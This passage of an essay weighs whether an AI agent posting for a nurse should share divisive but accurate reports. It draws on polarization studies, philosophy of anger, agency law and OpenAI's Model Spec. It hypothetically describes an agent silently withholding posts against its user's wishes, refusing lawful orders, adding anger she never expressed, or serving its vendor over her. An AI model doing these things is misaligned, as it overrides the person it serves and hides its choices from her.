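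Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth, two points on a 100-point scale, to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the change sound rather large, given that nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the following day, when the effects on emotions had already faded. Testing partisans in an election summer probably also made an effect easier to find.

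The experiment gives a rough idea of how much a single share might do. Seeing eleven extra posts a day for a week, or about 76 in total, lowered warmth by 2.48 points, around 0.03 points per post. If Item B had the same effect per view, and if such effects simply add up, one repost would barely change any one follower's attitude. Daily reposts like this might lower warmth by about a quarter of a point over a week in followers who saw them all. Both assumptions are crude, but an agent's individual decision clearly exposes followers to far fewer such posts than the experiment did.

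### Why did changing the whole feed have no such effect?

Other large experiments found no change in affective polarization. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes over periods of up to three months. A companion experiment that removed reshared posts from people's feeds didn't detectably change their opinions either.

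*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a similar test on X, but it separately measured the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They could measure both effects because about three quarters of the users had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one.

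Neither change affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. For people who switched the ranking on, the estimate was −0.004 standard deviations, and given the reported P value, an effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. If warmth scores have a standard deviation of around 25 points, the changes in the experiment on hostile posts were 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations. A test this precise should have detected an effect of that size, so a lack of participants is probably not why the results differ.

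A likelier reason is that the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts that a language model had scored as hostile. Turning on X's ranking changes the whole feed, adding entertainment as well as politics, and may not add much hostility. The combined measure could also be harder to move than a simple question about warmth, because few people change parties in seven weeks. Both findings could therefore be correct if concentrated hostility cools people's feelings slightly but an ordinary ranked feed adds too little of it for the effect to show.

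An agent adds or withholds particular posts, as in the first kind of experiment, but the posts end up among many others, as in the second. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day.

Switching the ranking on did change political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. They also found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts, and that posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Divisive content could similarly change what people think about asylum policy without making them report colder feelings towards anyone, so finding no effect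 on warmth doesn't rule out political consequences from sharing Item B.

Switching the ranking off did not reverse these opinions. This may explain Meta's null results, because people who have used a ranked feed for years already follow the accounts it recommended and keep seeing them when the ranking is gone. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

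Another limitation of these experiments is that they change what some people see while everyone else goes on posting as before. If ranking encourages politicians and newspapers to write more hostile posts, both the treated and control groups will see them, and comparing the groups will miss the effect.

### Do people think others are angrier than they are?

Even if a post doesn't change a reader's own feelings, it may change what the reader believes about other people's feelings. Carriere's *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* summarises five studies on this that Brady and colleagues published in 2023. The studies tested whether people overestimate how outraged others are when they post on social media, and what happens when a feed contains many posts for which people are likely to do so. Participants who saw such a feed judged their social network as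 a whole to be more outraged, considered outrage more socially appropriate, and saw more hostility between groups.

People have to infer an author's feelings from a few words, and Milli and colleagues' audit shows that the posts they see are angrier than what the accounts they follow typically post. Both lead people to overestimate how angry others are. A follower could come away thinking that everyone is furious about asylum hostels when most people have barely thought about them.

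An agent could make this worse in a way the studies didn't test, by expressing anger that possibly nobody feels. A person who writes an angry post is usually somewhat angry, but the nurse's agent might add "This is a disgrace" to Item B because such comments get replies. Her followers will still think she is outraged, and some may conclude that nurses in general are too. A bare repost carries less of this risk because it has no emotional words to misread, though followers may still guess at her reasons for sharing it.

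People who mistakenly think outrage is normal in their circle may express more of it themselves to fit in, or keep quiet if they disagree. But the five studies measured perceptions, so they can't show how often either happens.

### Does any of this change what people do?

Online behavior is the easiest kind to measure. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, changing the amount of hostile content had no statistically significant effect on how much people posted, replied, liked or reshared. The researchers conclude that any effect is probably small, which seems a little too confident for resharing. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they viewed, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and people who saw fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. Resharing is so rare that differences of this size could easily be chance, but the data don't rule out a meaningful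 effect.

The evidence that ranking changes whom people follow is firmer. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who switched to X's ranked feed followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts. A single share might therefore have a lasting effect. If one of the nurse's followers sees Item B and follows the account that posted it, that follower will keep seeing the account's posts long after forgetting the repost. The experiment tested the whole ranking system, so it didn't measure how often one share leads to a new follow.

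Evidence about offline behavior is much weaker. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook during the 2020 election. Leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform also removes messages from friends and local news along with the hostile posts, so the experiment is weak evidence about divisive content in particular.

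None of these experiments measured violence, harassment or discrimination against a group, and a two-point change in warmth shouldn't be treated as a small amount of violence. Most people who dislike the other party never attack anyone, and an attack may depend on a few people whose reactions an average can't reveal. Warmth is also a poor measure of democratic decline, which involves what politicians, courts and parties do as well as how voters feel about one another. The experiments don't rule out these harms, either. Detecting rare events would take much larger samples and studies that last longer than a week on X.

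### How much carries over to accurate posts?

Most of these studies didn't measure whether the posts were true. Piccardi and colleagues' language model could give a false accusation and an accurate quotation from a hostile speech the same score, and Milli and colleagues didn't ask about accuracy. Their results therefore describe a mixture of true claims, false claims and opinions, and don't show how much of the effect came from the true claims.

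Accurate posts may do less damage, since many are news reports in neutral language, like Item B. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people's feelings cooled more if they saw a larger share of posts that expressed animosity, opposed cooperation between the parties or dismissed facts that favour the other side. A court report does none of these by itself, but a comment that the nurse's agent adds to it might do all three.

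But accurate posts may also be harder to dismiss. Learning that a story was false gives a reader a reason to set it aside, but a reader who checks Item B will find that the court did convict the man. The closest thing to direct evidence is Allen and colleagues' work on accurate but misleading vaccine headlines, though people may respond differently to news about a group they already distrust.

None of the experiments used posts chosen by an agent for a real account holder, so the effect of delegation is also unknown. Piccardi and colleagues inserted posts from other participants' feeds, whereas the nurse's followers would see Item B under the name of someone they know and may trust on hospitals, though perhaps not on crime. That might make it more persuasive. If she discloses the agent, her followers might instead discount the post, much as some participants in Liu and colleagues' interviews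 thought less of attention that took the sender no effort. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same accurate report from a friend, from a friend's disclosed agent, or not at all, and then asking how they feel about the group in the report.

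## What is lost when divisive truths are held back?

An agent could avoid any harm Items A and B might do by amplifying neither. But that would help the managers who hid the hospital deaths, because people seldom demand an inquiry into something that hasn't made them angry. This is probably the most familiar reason for passing on enraging facts. Other defenders of amplification argue that anger can be right even if it achieves nothing, that people with little power need anger in order to be heard, and that everyone has an interest in true information, whatever its tone.

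### Does outrage lead to action?

Most people who know about an injustice do nothing about it. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of social psychology research, describes anger as the typical emotion of protest, because it gives people a motive that awareness alone does not.

The psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara defended outrage on these grounds in a 2018 paper, *The Upside of Outrage*. According to Penn State's *Does putting the brakes on outrage bottle up social change?*, they thought moral psychologists had judged outrage mostly by its immediate effects, such as worse quarrels and low-effort gestures, while research on relations between groups had found longer-term benefits. In one study they cite, women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. Those who became angry were more likely to intend to campaign for equal pay, and more likely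 to take part in political action later.

Brady and Crockett, in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, agreed that outrage can motivate people but argued that on social media it does more harm than good. Anger makes people worse at weighing long-term consequences. Posting also takes so little effort that outrage no longer indicates which causes most deserve a joint effort. At the time they were writing, 245 migrant children were still separated from their parents, while many Americans were furious about a tweet in which Donald Trump called a woman "Horseface". Spring, Cameron and Cikara published a reply, and Spring conceded in Scientific American's *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?* that researchers still don't know which conditions turn outrage into activism and which into aggression.

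The most direct test of this dispute is *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions and nearly 1.3 million X posts that linked to them. Leach and colleagues scored the posts for outrage, using the Digital Outrage Classifier, and for three other kinds of language. In the table, 1 means no relationship, and a number above 1 means that petitions whose posts contained more of that language got more likes, reposts or signatures.

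| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outrage | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Calls to act, such as "vote leave" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Group identity, such as "we" and "us" | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Concern for others, such as "generous" | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Leach and colleagues found that posts expressing outrage spread further, but their petitions got no more signatures. Petitions with more reposts got more signatures, so outrage was associated with slightly more signatures through reposts (1.03). Among petitions with the same number of reposts, outrage was associated with slightly fewer signatures (0.98), and the two effects roughly cancel out.

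The data are correlational, so they can't show that outrage used up people's willingness to sign. Results from other petition studies are also mixed. Kim, Jeong and colleagues studied Korean and English petitions in *How Do Moral Emotions Shape Political Participation?* and found that emotions about other people's suffering increased both signing and sharing. But FIU Business describes an analysis of 45,377 Change.org petitions that found many more moral cues in the least-signed quarter.

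Signatures are also an imperfect test for a case like Item A, because a concealed scandal first needs attention. One former ward clerk who sees the report and comes forward could matter more than a thousand signatures. The petition evidence supports spreading the report, but it gives the agent little reason to add angry commentary. A plain sentence about the patients and a link to the regulator's complaints page would probably help more.

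Repetition may also make readers care less about Item A after its tenth repost than after its first. Daniel Effron and William Brady write, in an abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Normalizing* (2025), that repeatedly hearing the same information about a wrong dampens people's emotions, which can make them condemn it less.

### Anger that fits the facts

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan rejects an inference that a cautious agent might draw, that it should leave enraging posts alone if outrage often fails to change anything. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2017) begins with a 1965 debate in which the novelist James Baldwin described what white Americans had done to black Americans. His opponent, William F. Buckley, did not dispute the history but warned that black anger would only make matters worse and would meet with white violence.

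Srinivasan assumes for the sake of argument that Buckley was right about the consequences. She argues that this leaves open whether the anger is apt, meaning that it fits the facts. Suppose an unfaithful lover tells his partner not to get angry because it will only make him cheat more. His prediction may be correct, but he has given her a second reason to be angry.

Srinivasan argues that anger is apt only if the angry person knows of a genuine moral violation, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. She thinks such anger is valuable in the way that appreciating beauty is, because it involves feeling how bad something is as well as knowing it. By expressing it, people also mark the wrong publicly and call on others to recognise it. Victims who have to suppress apt anger to protect themselves therefore suffer an additional wrong, which she calls affective injustice. She accepts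 that giving up one's anger may sometimes be worth it, but she thinks that people who recommend this must explain why prudence should take priority.

This is a serious objection to withholding Item A because the report would upset people. The bereaved families have good reason to be angry, and the agent would be treating their anger as a nuisance.

But the same conditions count against an agent that writes angry comments. The nurse hasn't read the report, so she doesn't yet have her own reason to be angry about it. If the agent adds "This is a disgrace", it expresses anger that she could not aptly feel. A bare repost gives her followers the facts that could make anger apt and lets them decide how to react.

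In Item B, anger at the man who committed the assault is apt, but anger at the other hostel residents is not, because they did nothing wrong. Srinivasan would excuse people whose anger rests on a mistaken but justified belief, but would still call their anger inapt. This applies to a follower who has seen only the agent's lopsided selection of crime reports and believes hostel residents are unusually violent.

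Srinivasan's argument applies only partly here, because it mainly concerns victims of injustice and largely sets aside uninvolved third parties, which is what most of the nurse's followers are. She also allows that there may be moral reasons against anger that harms other people, who in Item B would be refugees. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds her argument persuasive but points out that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. An agent would need such a theory to tell moral violations from mere grievances, and its users do not share one. Philosophers also disagree about the conditions for apt anger. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects the requirement that a person's reason for anger match the fact that justifies it.

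### Who needs outrage to be heard?

A hospital trust can hire lawyers and a press office, while a patient's daughter may have only her account of what happened and any sympathy it draws from strangers. *Morality in the anthropocene* is otherwise critical of online outrage, but it credits mass sharing with giving an outlet to people the mainstream media might have ignored. It adds that awareness does not directly lead to action, and that today's protests, though larger than most in history, have led to far less policy change.

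People with little power are also penalized more for showing anger. Spring notes in Scientific American that people see black women as inappropriately angry more often than they do others, and perceive even mild anger in a black man as extreme. An agent whose detector was trained on biased labels would hold back their complaints more often than other people's.

Brady and Crockett agree that people often use calls for civility to protect unjust arrangements. But they argue that outrage can silence the groups it is supposed to help. Their example is the campaign of abuse that drove the black actor Leslie Jones off Twitter after she starred in *Ghostbusters*. They also cite a survey in which 27% of American adults had refrained from posting something after witnessing online harassment.

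The argument from power therefore depends on who is angry with whom. It is a strong reason to share Item A, whose targets can defend themselves. Item B is harder, because asylum seekers can do little to answer a hostile town, but the person the man assaulted may be powerless too. If the police had ignored the victim for months because the case was embarrassing, a report of the conviction would be worth spreading for the same reason as the hospital report.

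### What do listeners lose?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of open discussion, John Stuart Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true or contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them. Later theorists put more weight on the audience. In 1948, Alexander Meiklejohn argued that free speech mattered chiefly because voters need to hear whatever bears on their decisions. In 1979, T. M. Scanlon distinguished the interests of speakers, listeners and bystanders. This distinction is useful here because the hostel residents are bystanders to a conversation between the nurse and her followers.

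An intermediary that removes true reports because of their tone interferes with the listeners' interest, even if it tells them nothing false. Followers who see only pleasant news about the hospital may vote to keep the managers' political allies in office.

In the Meta experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) also tested how much people learn from what others pass on. They randomly assigned some Facebook users to feeds without reshared posts for three months, as described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*. This was a large change, since reshares make up more than a quarter of the posts that Facebook users see, according to George Washington University's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023).

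*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the researchers expected people whose feeds had no reshares to become less polarized and less well informed. Participants saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but they did not become significantly less polarized. Andrew Guess, the lead author, told Princeton SPIA that reshares inform people on balance because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones (*Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

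This is the best evidence that people know less about the news when shared posts are held back, and it counts against having agents avoid politics altogether. The loss of knowledge was clear among the participants, though Guess and colleagues are less sure that it would hold for all Facebook users. But the experiment removed all reshared posts, from election results to insults. A rule aimed only at divisive posts would remove less news and, as the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests, might do more for relations between groups. News knowledge is also a narrow measure. Someone who has read eight accurate reports of assaults by hostel residents would do well in a quiz about recent events and still have a badly wrong idea of how dangerous the residents are.

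Mill thought that how much protection words deserve depends on the circumstances. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but he would also let the authorities punish someone who said so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. An agent that posts Item B on an ordinary day is closer to the newspaper, but if it posts it to a local group while a crowd gathers outside the hostel, it is closer to the man addressing the mob.

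### Why is a rule against divisive content not neutral?

A rule against sharing divisive content sounds impartial because it mentions no party or group, but it usually benefits the people whom the truth would embarrass. If a true story would embarrass a hospital's managers, for example, they are better off when nobody shares it. The affected families need thousands of people to share it, so a rule that reduces sharing for everyone harms only them.

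Mill noticed a similar bias in complaints about manners. He observed that people condemn invective and sarcasm mainly when someone uses them against the prevailing opinion, and may even praise their use in its defense.

Who benefits from the rule depends on how it defines divisiveness. A rule based on tone will mostly catch posts about Item A. A rule based on the expected reaction is more likely to catch Item B, but it will also protect the politicians whose supporters are most easily angered. If half a town gets furious whenever anyone criticises its corrupt mayor, accurate reports about him will count as divisive, and his supporters could suppress a story by getting angry about it.

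An exemption for wrongdoing by powerful people would let agents share Item A, but someone would have to decide who counts as powerful, and partisans disagree about that. Sharing everything accurate isn't neutral either, because a ranking system that rewards replies would then determine which posts spread.

### Is declining to amplify a form of censorship?

Nobody would accuse the nurse of censorship for scrolling past the hospital story. The newspaper's right to publish does not entitle it to her 4,000 followers. If her agent scrolls past the story instead, the article stays online, other people can share it, and she can still post it herself. This is a good reply to the claim that an agent must pass on every important truth, and it seems decisive for one agent and one widely reported story.

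More is lost by holding back a true story when people depend on sharing to find it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed the pages of 40 news organisations, which could still post freely after Facebook changed its ranking. It finds that reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news pages rose. The researchers rule out a fall in the supply of news, in interest in it or in the number of Facebook users as the cause. Reactions are not the same as views, and part of the decline may have been welcome because low-quality sources lost the most. Still, a platform can make news much harder to come across without deleting any of it. Agents could do the same if one developer's caution determined what millions of accounts share.

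The reply also depends on the story having another outlet. If a national newspaper has published Item A, the nurse's followers will probably hear about it anyway. If the only source is a post by a patient's daughter with 40 followers, the nurse's account may be one of the few that could spread it, although the agent would then have to confirm that the post is true without a newsroom's help.

The reply is also weaker if the agent doesn't tell the nurse what it held back. She can share the report herself only if she knows it exists, and she may not know because the agent reads her feed for her. If the agent tells her that it left out a story about avoidable deaths at a hospital, she can overrule it.

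## What does an agent owe the person it acts for?

An agent that tells the nurse which stories it left out is doing what American law expects of human agents. The standard summary of that law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out rules that courts had developed case by case. The rules cover estate agents, brokers, company officers and anyone else who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Agents must tell the person they act for any facts that matter to the job and that the person would want to know. They also owe that person loyalty, obedience and care, duties that bear more directly on which stories to share.

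### The duties of human agents

Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. An agent may not profit from the position, or serve someone with opposing interests, unless the principal agrees. Obedience means staying within the authority the principal has given and following her lawful instructions. Care means working with the skill and diligence people normally expect in that line of work.

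A human publicist working for the nurse would be disloyal if he reposted Item A because a rival hospital was paying him, disobedient if he reposted it after she had told him to avoid hospital news, and careless if he reposted it without opening the link.

An agent doesn't have to follow an unlawful instruction, and if he libels somebody on the principal's orders, he is liable himself. But he owes his duties as an agent only to the principal. The publicist owes the hostel residents no more than any other member of the public does, so if the nurse may lawfully repost Item B, agency law gives the publicist no separate reason to refuse. He can still resign if he finds the work distasteful.

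What he owes the nurse depends largely on how far his authority extends. He has what lawyers call actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what she has said and done, that she wants him to do it. This authority covers steps necessary or incidental to the goals she has set.

### Can a job excuse what would otherwise be wrong?

Role morality is the idea that a job can permit or even require acts that would be wrong for anyone else. Henry Brougham gave the most famous statement of it in 1820, when he defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords. He said that an advocate knows only one person in the world, his client, and must save that client no matter how much this harms others.

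Charles Fried offered a gentler defence in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). People may give their friends more attention than they give strangers who need it more, and Fried thought a lawyer could favour a client in the same way. A client who doesn't understand the law also needs somebody on her side to help her use her rights. Fried held that a lawyer may not lie or humiliate a witness, because he would be committing those wrongs personally, but may use an unjust legal rule in his client's favour.

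David Luban argues in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that the strength of this excuse depends on the institution behind it. A lawyer who does something harsh must show that his duty requires it, that his role requires the duty, that the institution requires the role, and that the institution is worth having. Luban thinks the argument works for criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state, but much less well for a company's lawyers in a civil case. Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), discusses the executioner Charles-Henri Sanson, who served the French king and later beheaded him for the revolutionaries. Applbaum argues that a role doesn't change what an act is. A lawyer who deceives a jury has still deceived people, and he needs a justification that takes them into account.

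A press officer has a weaker excuse than a lawyer for presenting only one side. In court, the other side has its own lawyer, and a judge can exclude unfair evidence. A press officer who releases only the true facts that hurt a rival relies on journalists to find the rest. Social media has even fewer safeguards, because nobody has the job of answering the nurse's repost on behalf of the hostel residents, and the ranking algorithm may promote the angriest reply over the best one.

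Fried's point about helping people use their rights still holds. The nurse is entitled to speak, and an agent that helps her say what she has decided to say respects that. This is a fairly good excuse for carrying out her orders but a poor one for picking a target for her, because at that point she hasn't decided to say anything.

### Where software differs from a publicist

The American Law Institute commented in 2006 that computer programs are tools of the people who use them and cannot be agents in the legal sense. An AI agent therefore has no legal duties to the nurse, although she and the companies involved may have their own. Saying that the agent owes her loyalty means that its developer ought to build it to act loyally.

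A publicist also has personal reasons to refuse to spread something vile, since it could damage his name and he would have to live with having done it. These reasons don't easily apply to software, so an AI agent's case for refusing has to rest mostly on what the post would do to other people.

An AI agent's loyalty is also harder to check than a publicist's. If a newspaper paid the publicist to promote its stories, he would have to tell the nurse. The agent's tendencies come from training she can't inspect, done by a company with millions of other customers and its own commercial interests. The agent may favour certain stories without anyone intending it.

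Finally, the agent may know much less about her life than a publicist would. If Item A is about the hospital where she works, she could lose her job over the repost. A publicist would know where she works, but an agent that has only her posts and one-line instruction might not.

### What has the nurse authorised?

If the nurse says "repost this report on the court case", the agent has her authority to share Item B. She chose the report, and the agent only posts it. Pattison and colleagues draw on an old principle here, that a delegate exercises an entitlement held by the person it acts for and needs none of its own. By the same principle, the nurse can't authorise the agent to do anything she isn't entitled to do herself.

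She has authorized the repost but not an added comment such as "This is a disgrace". The agent still owes her a duty of care, so it should tell her before posting if the report is four years old or the man has since won an appeal.

When the nurse approves a draft, her approval authorises the agent to post it, provided she has actually read it. An instruction to "keep my account active and help it grow" is much less clear. The test is what a reasonable agent would believe she wants, and people leave a great deal unsaid because they assume it is obvious. Someone could argue that the instruction covers sharing Item B, since it would probably attract replies. But a café owner who tells a new manager to bring in more customers has not authorised a political banner in the window, even if it would bring them in.

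She also bears the consequences of the agent's chosen method. Her colleagues will think she wanted to talk about asylum seekers, and telling them software chose the post may not help much. The clone owners Liu and colleagues interviewed expected to take responsibility for whatever their clones did, which is a reason for the agent not to risk its user's reputation.

The nurse's silence after the repost of Item B doesn't necessarily count as approval. In law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, but ordinarily only if she knows the important facts. If the nurse sees the repost and leaves it up, she has arguably ratified it, but she hasn't if she never looked.

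A small calculation shows when a loyal agent should ask. Let *q* be the chance that the nurse would welcome a post, *G* its benefit to her if she would, *L* the cost to her if she wouldn't, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If she answers and the agent does as she says, the expected values are:

post without asking = *q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

ask first = *q* × *G* − *c*

hold back = 0

The values below are invented, with *G* set at 1 and *c* at 0.2.

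| Content | *q* | *L* | Post without asking | Ask first | Hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo of the ward's garden | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Item A | 0.70 | 10 | −2.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Item B | 0.15 | 10 | −8.35 | −0.05 | 0 |

The agent should post the photo, ask about Item A and leave Item B alone. She would probably like to share Item A, but a mistake about her employer would harm her so much that the agent should check first. The result for Item B is less stable, since asking would become the best choice if the chance that she would welcome it rose above 20%.

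The calculation includes only the effects on the nurse. It leaves out the bereaved families and the hostel residents, so it describes only the agent's loyalty to its user.

### What she clicks on, what she says and what she would endorse

The value of *q* also depends on what counts as the nurse welcoming a post. She may open every story about hostel crime when she can't sleep, but say, if asked, that she wants her account to be about nursing. If she learned that hostel residents commit assault no more often than their neighbours, she might be ashamed to have shared a string of crime stories about them.

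The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, so a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Clicks record the first kind of desire. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, for instance, participants didn't much want the political tweets that the ranking picked for them. An agent that treated the nurse's late-night reading as an instruction would make public a habit she may dislike in herself.

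What she says is better evidence, partly because she can correct it. But people say flattering things about themselves, and a wish she typed in March may be out of date by November. Nobody can observe what she would endorse on reflection, though that seems the best standard. Someone has to predict it, and the prediction may reflect the predictor's views more than hers. For example, a model that predicts she would favour generous asylum laws if she thought harder may be reproducing the political leanings of its training data.

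Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will serve the goals people endorse on reflection, rather than the engagement platforms optimise for. They recognise that this is risky when agents handle political information, but reply that the alternative is a ranking system that isn't accountable to the user at all. This is a good reply about what the nurse reads, but it is less persuasive about what is posted under her name, because there the alternative is that she decides for herself or her account posts nothing for an evening.

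### Paternalism and servility

Critics of a cautious agent will call it paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for her own good, and John Stuart Mill thought that her own good never justified doing so by force. The charge fits an agent that refuses the nurse's request to repost Item A because she might regret it. It fits less well if she has given only a standing instruction, since she has made no choice about Item A for the agent to override.

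Refusing to repost Item B for the refugees' sake isn't paternalism, because the refusal isn't meant to benefit the user. The better objection is that it replaces her judgement with the developer's. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI gives this as a reason for having them follow instructions. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

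This is a strong argument against refusing lawful orders, but it has less force when the user has given no order about the item. An agent that has to pick five posts from a thousand uses some judgement that its developer shaped, whether it picks Item B or the garden post.

The opposite charge is servility. A servile agent does whatever satisfies the literal instruction and uses the instruction as an excuse. If it shares Item B because the nurse "asked for growth", it puts her follower count ahead of her interests, which a loyal publicist wouldn't do.

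A sensible human assistant avoids both faults. If the nurse orders a repost, he says "this is four years old, are you sure?" and then does as she decides. If she hasn't told him what to do with a contentious post, he asks. One hard case remains. Suppose she tells her agent to repost every report of a crime by a hostel resident and nothing about other crimes. Each report may be accurate, but her followers will end up with a false belief about the residents. A lawyer who presents one-sided evidence can say that the other side will answer it, but her agent has no such defence. It can tell her that the crime rates are equal and offer to add the figure. If she says no, loyalty is a reason to obey, but everyone's duty not to mislead people is a reason to refuse.

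### Proposals for loyal and law-following agents

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar worry more about agents that serve someone other than the user. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), they argue that agents controlled by large platforms could increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave those platforms. They want "agent advocates" that users control and that act in users' interests. To make these possible, they propose public access to computing power, shared technical protocols and safety standards, and market regulation.

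Their distinction is useful in the nurse's case, though knowing who installed the agent doesn't fully settle which kind it is. If she runs the agent on her own laptop but it learns from likes and replies, it is partly working for the platform, because the platform's ranking determines what it learns. An agent that was really her advocate would check whether the new followers were any use to her.

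But loyalty to the user does not protect the hostel residents. A perfectly loyal agent of an anti-refugee campaigner would share Item B. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose one limit on loyalty in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when their principals order it, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They also suggest that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, which would avoid the problem that software is not a legal person.

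This would stop the nurse's agent from joining a campaign of criminal harassment. But sharing an accurate report of a public trial is usually lawful, so an agent could share only reports of hostel crimes and still follow the law. For lawful posts, much of the answer comes from the developers' own rules.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Its core is a chain of command, in which every instruction has a level of authority and higher levels override lower ones.

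| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person using the product | The developer or OpenAI |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Model Spec | Anyone, even implicitly through context |

The Model Spec also has default rules at the developer and user levels. A user can override a user-level default only with an explicit instruction. Posts that the agent reads have no authority, so a post that says "share this if you care about patients" doesn't count as an instruction.

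The order of these levels can divide the agent's loyalty between the nurse and its vendor. If she buys a ready-made social media agent, the vendor is the developer, so its instructions outrank hers. A vendor's instruction to "maximise replies" would then override her wishes for her own account, unless a higher rule prevented it. A human publicist would need her consent to serve both her and the vendor.

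OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The company has reorganised the rest around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes:

- faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation
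- minimising harm, including the foreseeable consequences of what the model does
- honesty and transparency
- human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves
- care, including attention to the circumstances of those affected

The hostel residents could count under both harm and care. But as Mowshowitz points out, the five values often conflict, and listing them doesn't determine how much weight each one gets.

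In the 2025 version, a root-level rule required the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer methods that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. Mowshowitz reports that this is now a user-level default, which the user can explicitly override. He regrets the change, although according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. If the nurse says "post it, I don't care who it upsets", she has probably overridden the default. If she says only "help it grow", she hasn't, so the agent should still try to limit harm to other people.

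In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns about paternalism. It says a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful where its users failed to foresee something, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model may raise this and help the user think, but it may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

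If the nurse tells the agent to write an angry post about Item B, the agent can warn her, but it should not quietly drop the post because it predicts she would thank it tomorrow. Likewise, it should not share Item B unless she decides to, even if it predicts she would enjoy sharing it.

New guidance on context in OpenAI's Model Spec supports this reading. Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference, and that inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user if the bank details have changed. The nurse's agent could reasonably treat a first post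 about asylum as a similar change and check with the nurse.

The model should also respect the setting in which someone told it something. In another of Cornelißen's examples, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal it. If the nurse once complained to her agent about the hostel, she was talking in private, and the agent shouldn't turn the complaint into a public position. Newsroom America adds that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

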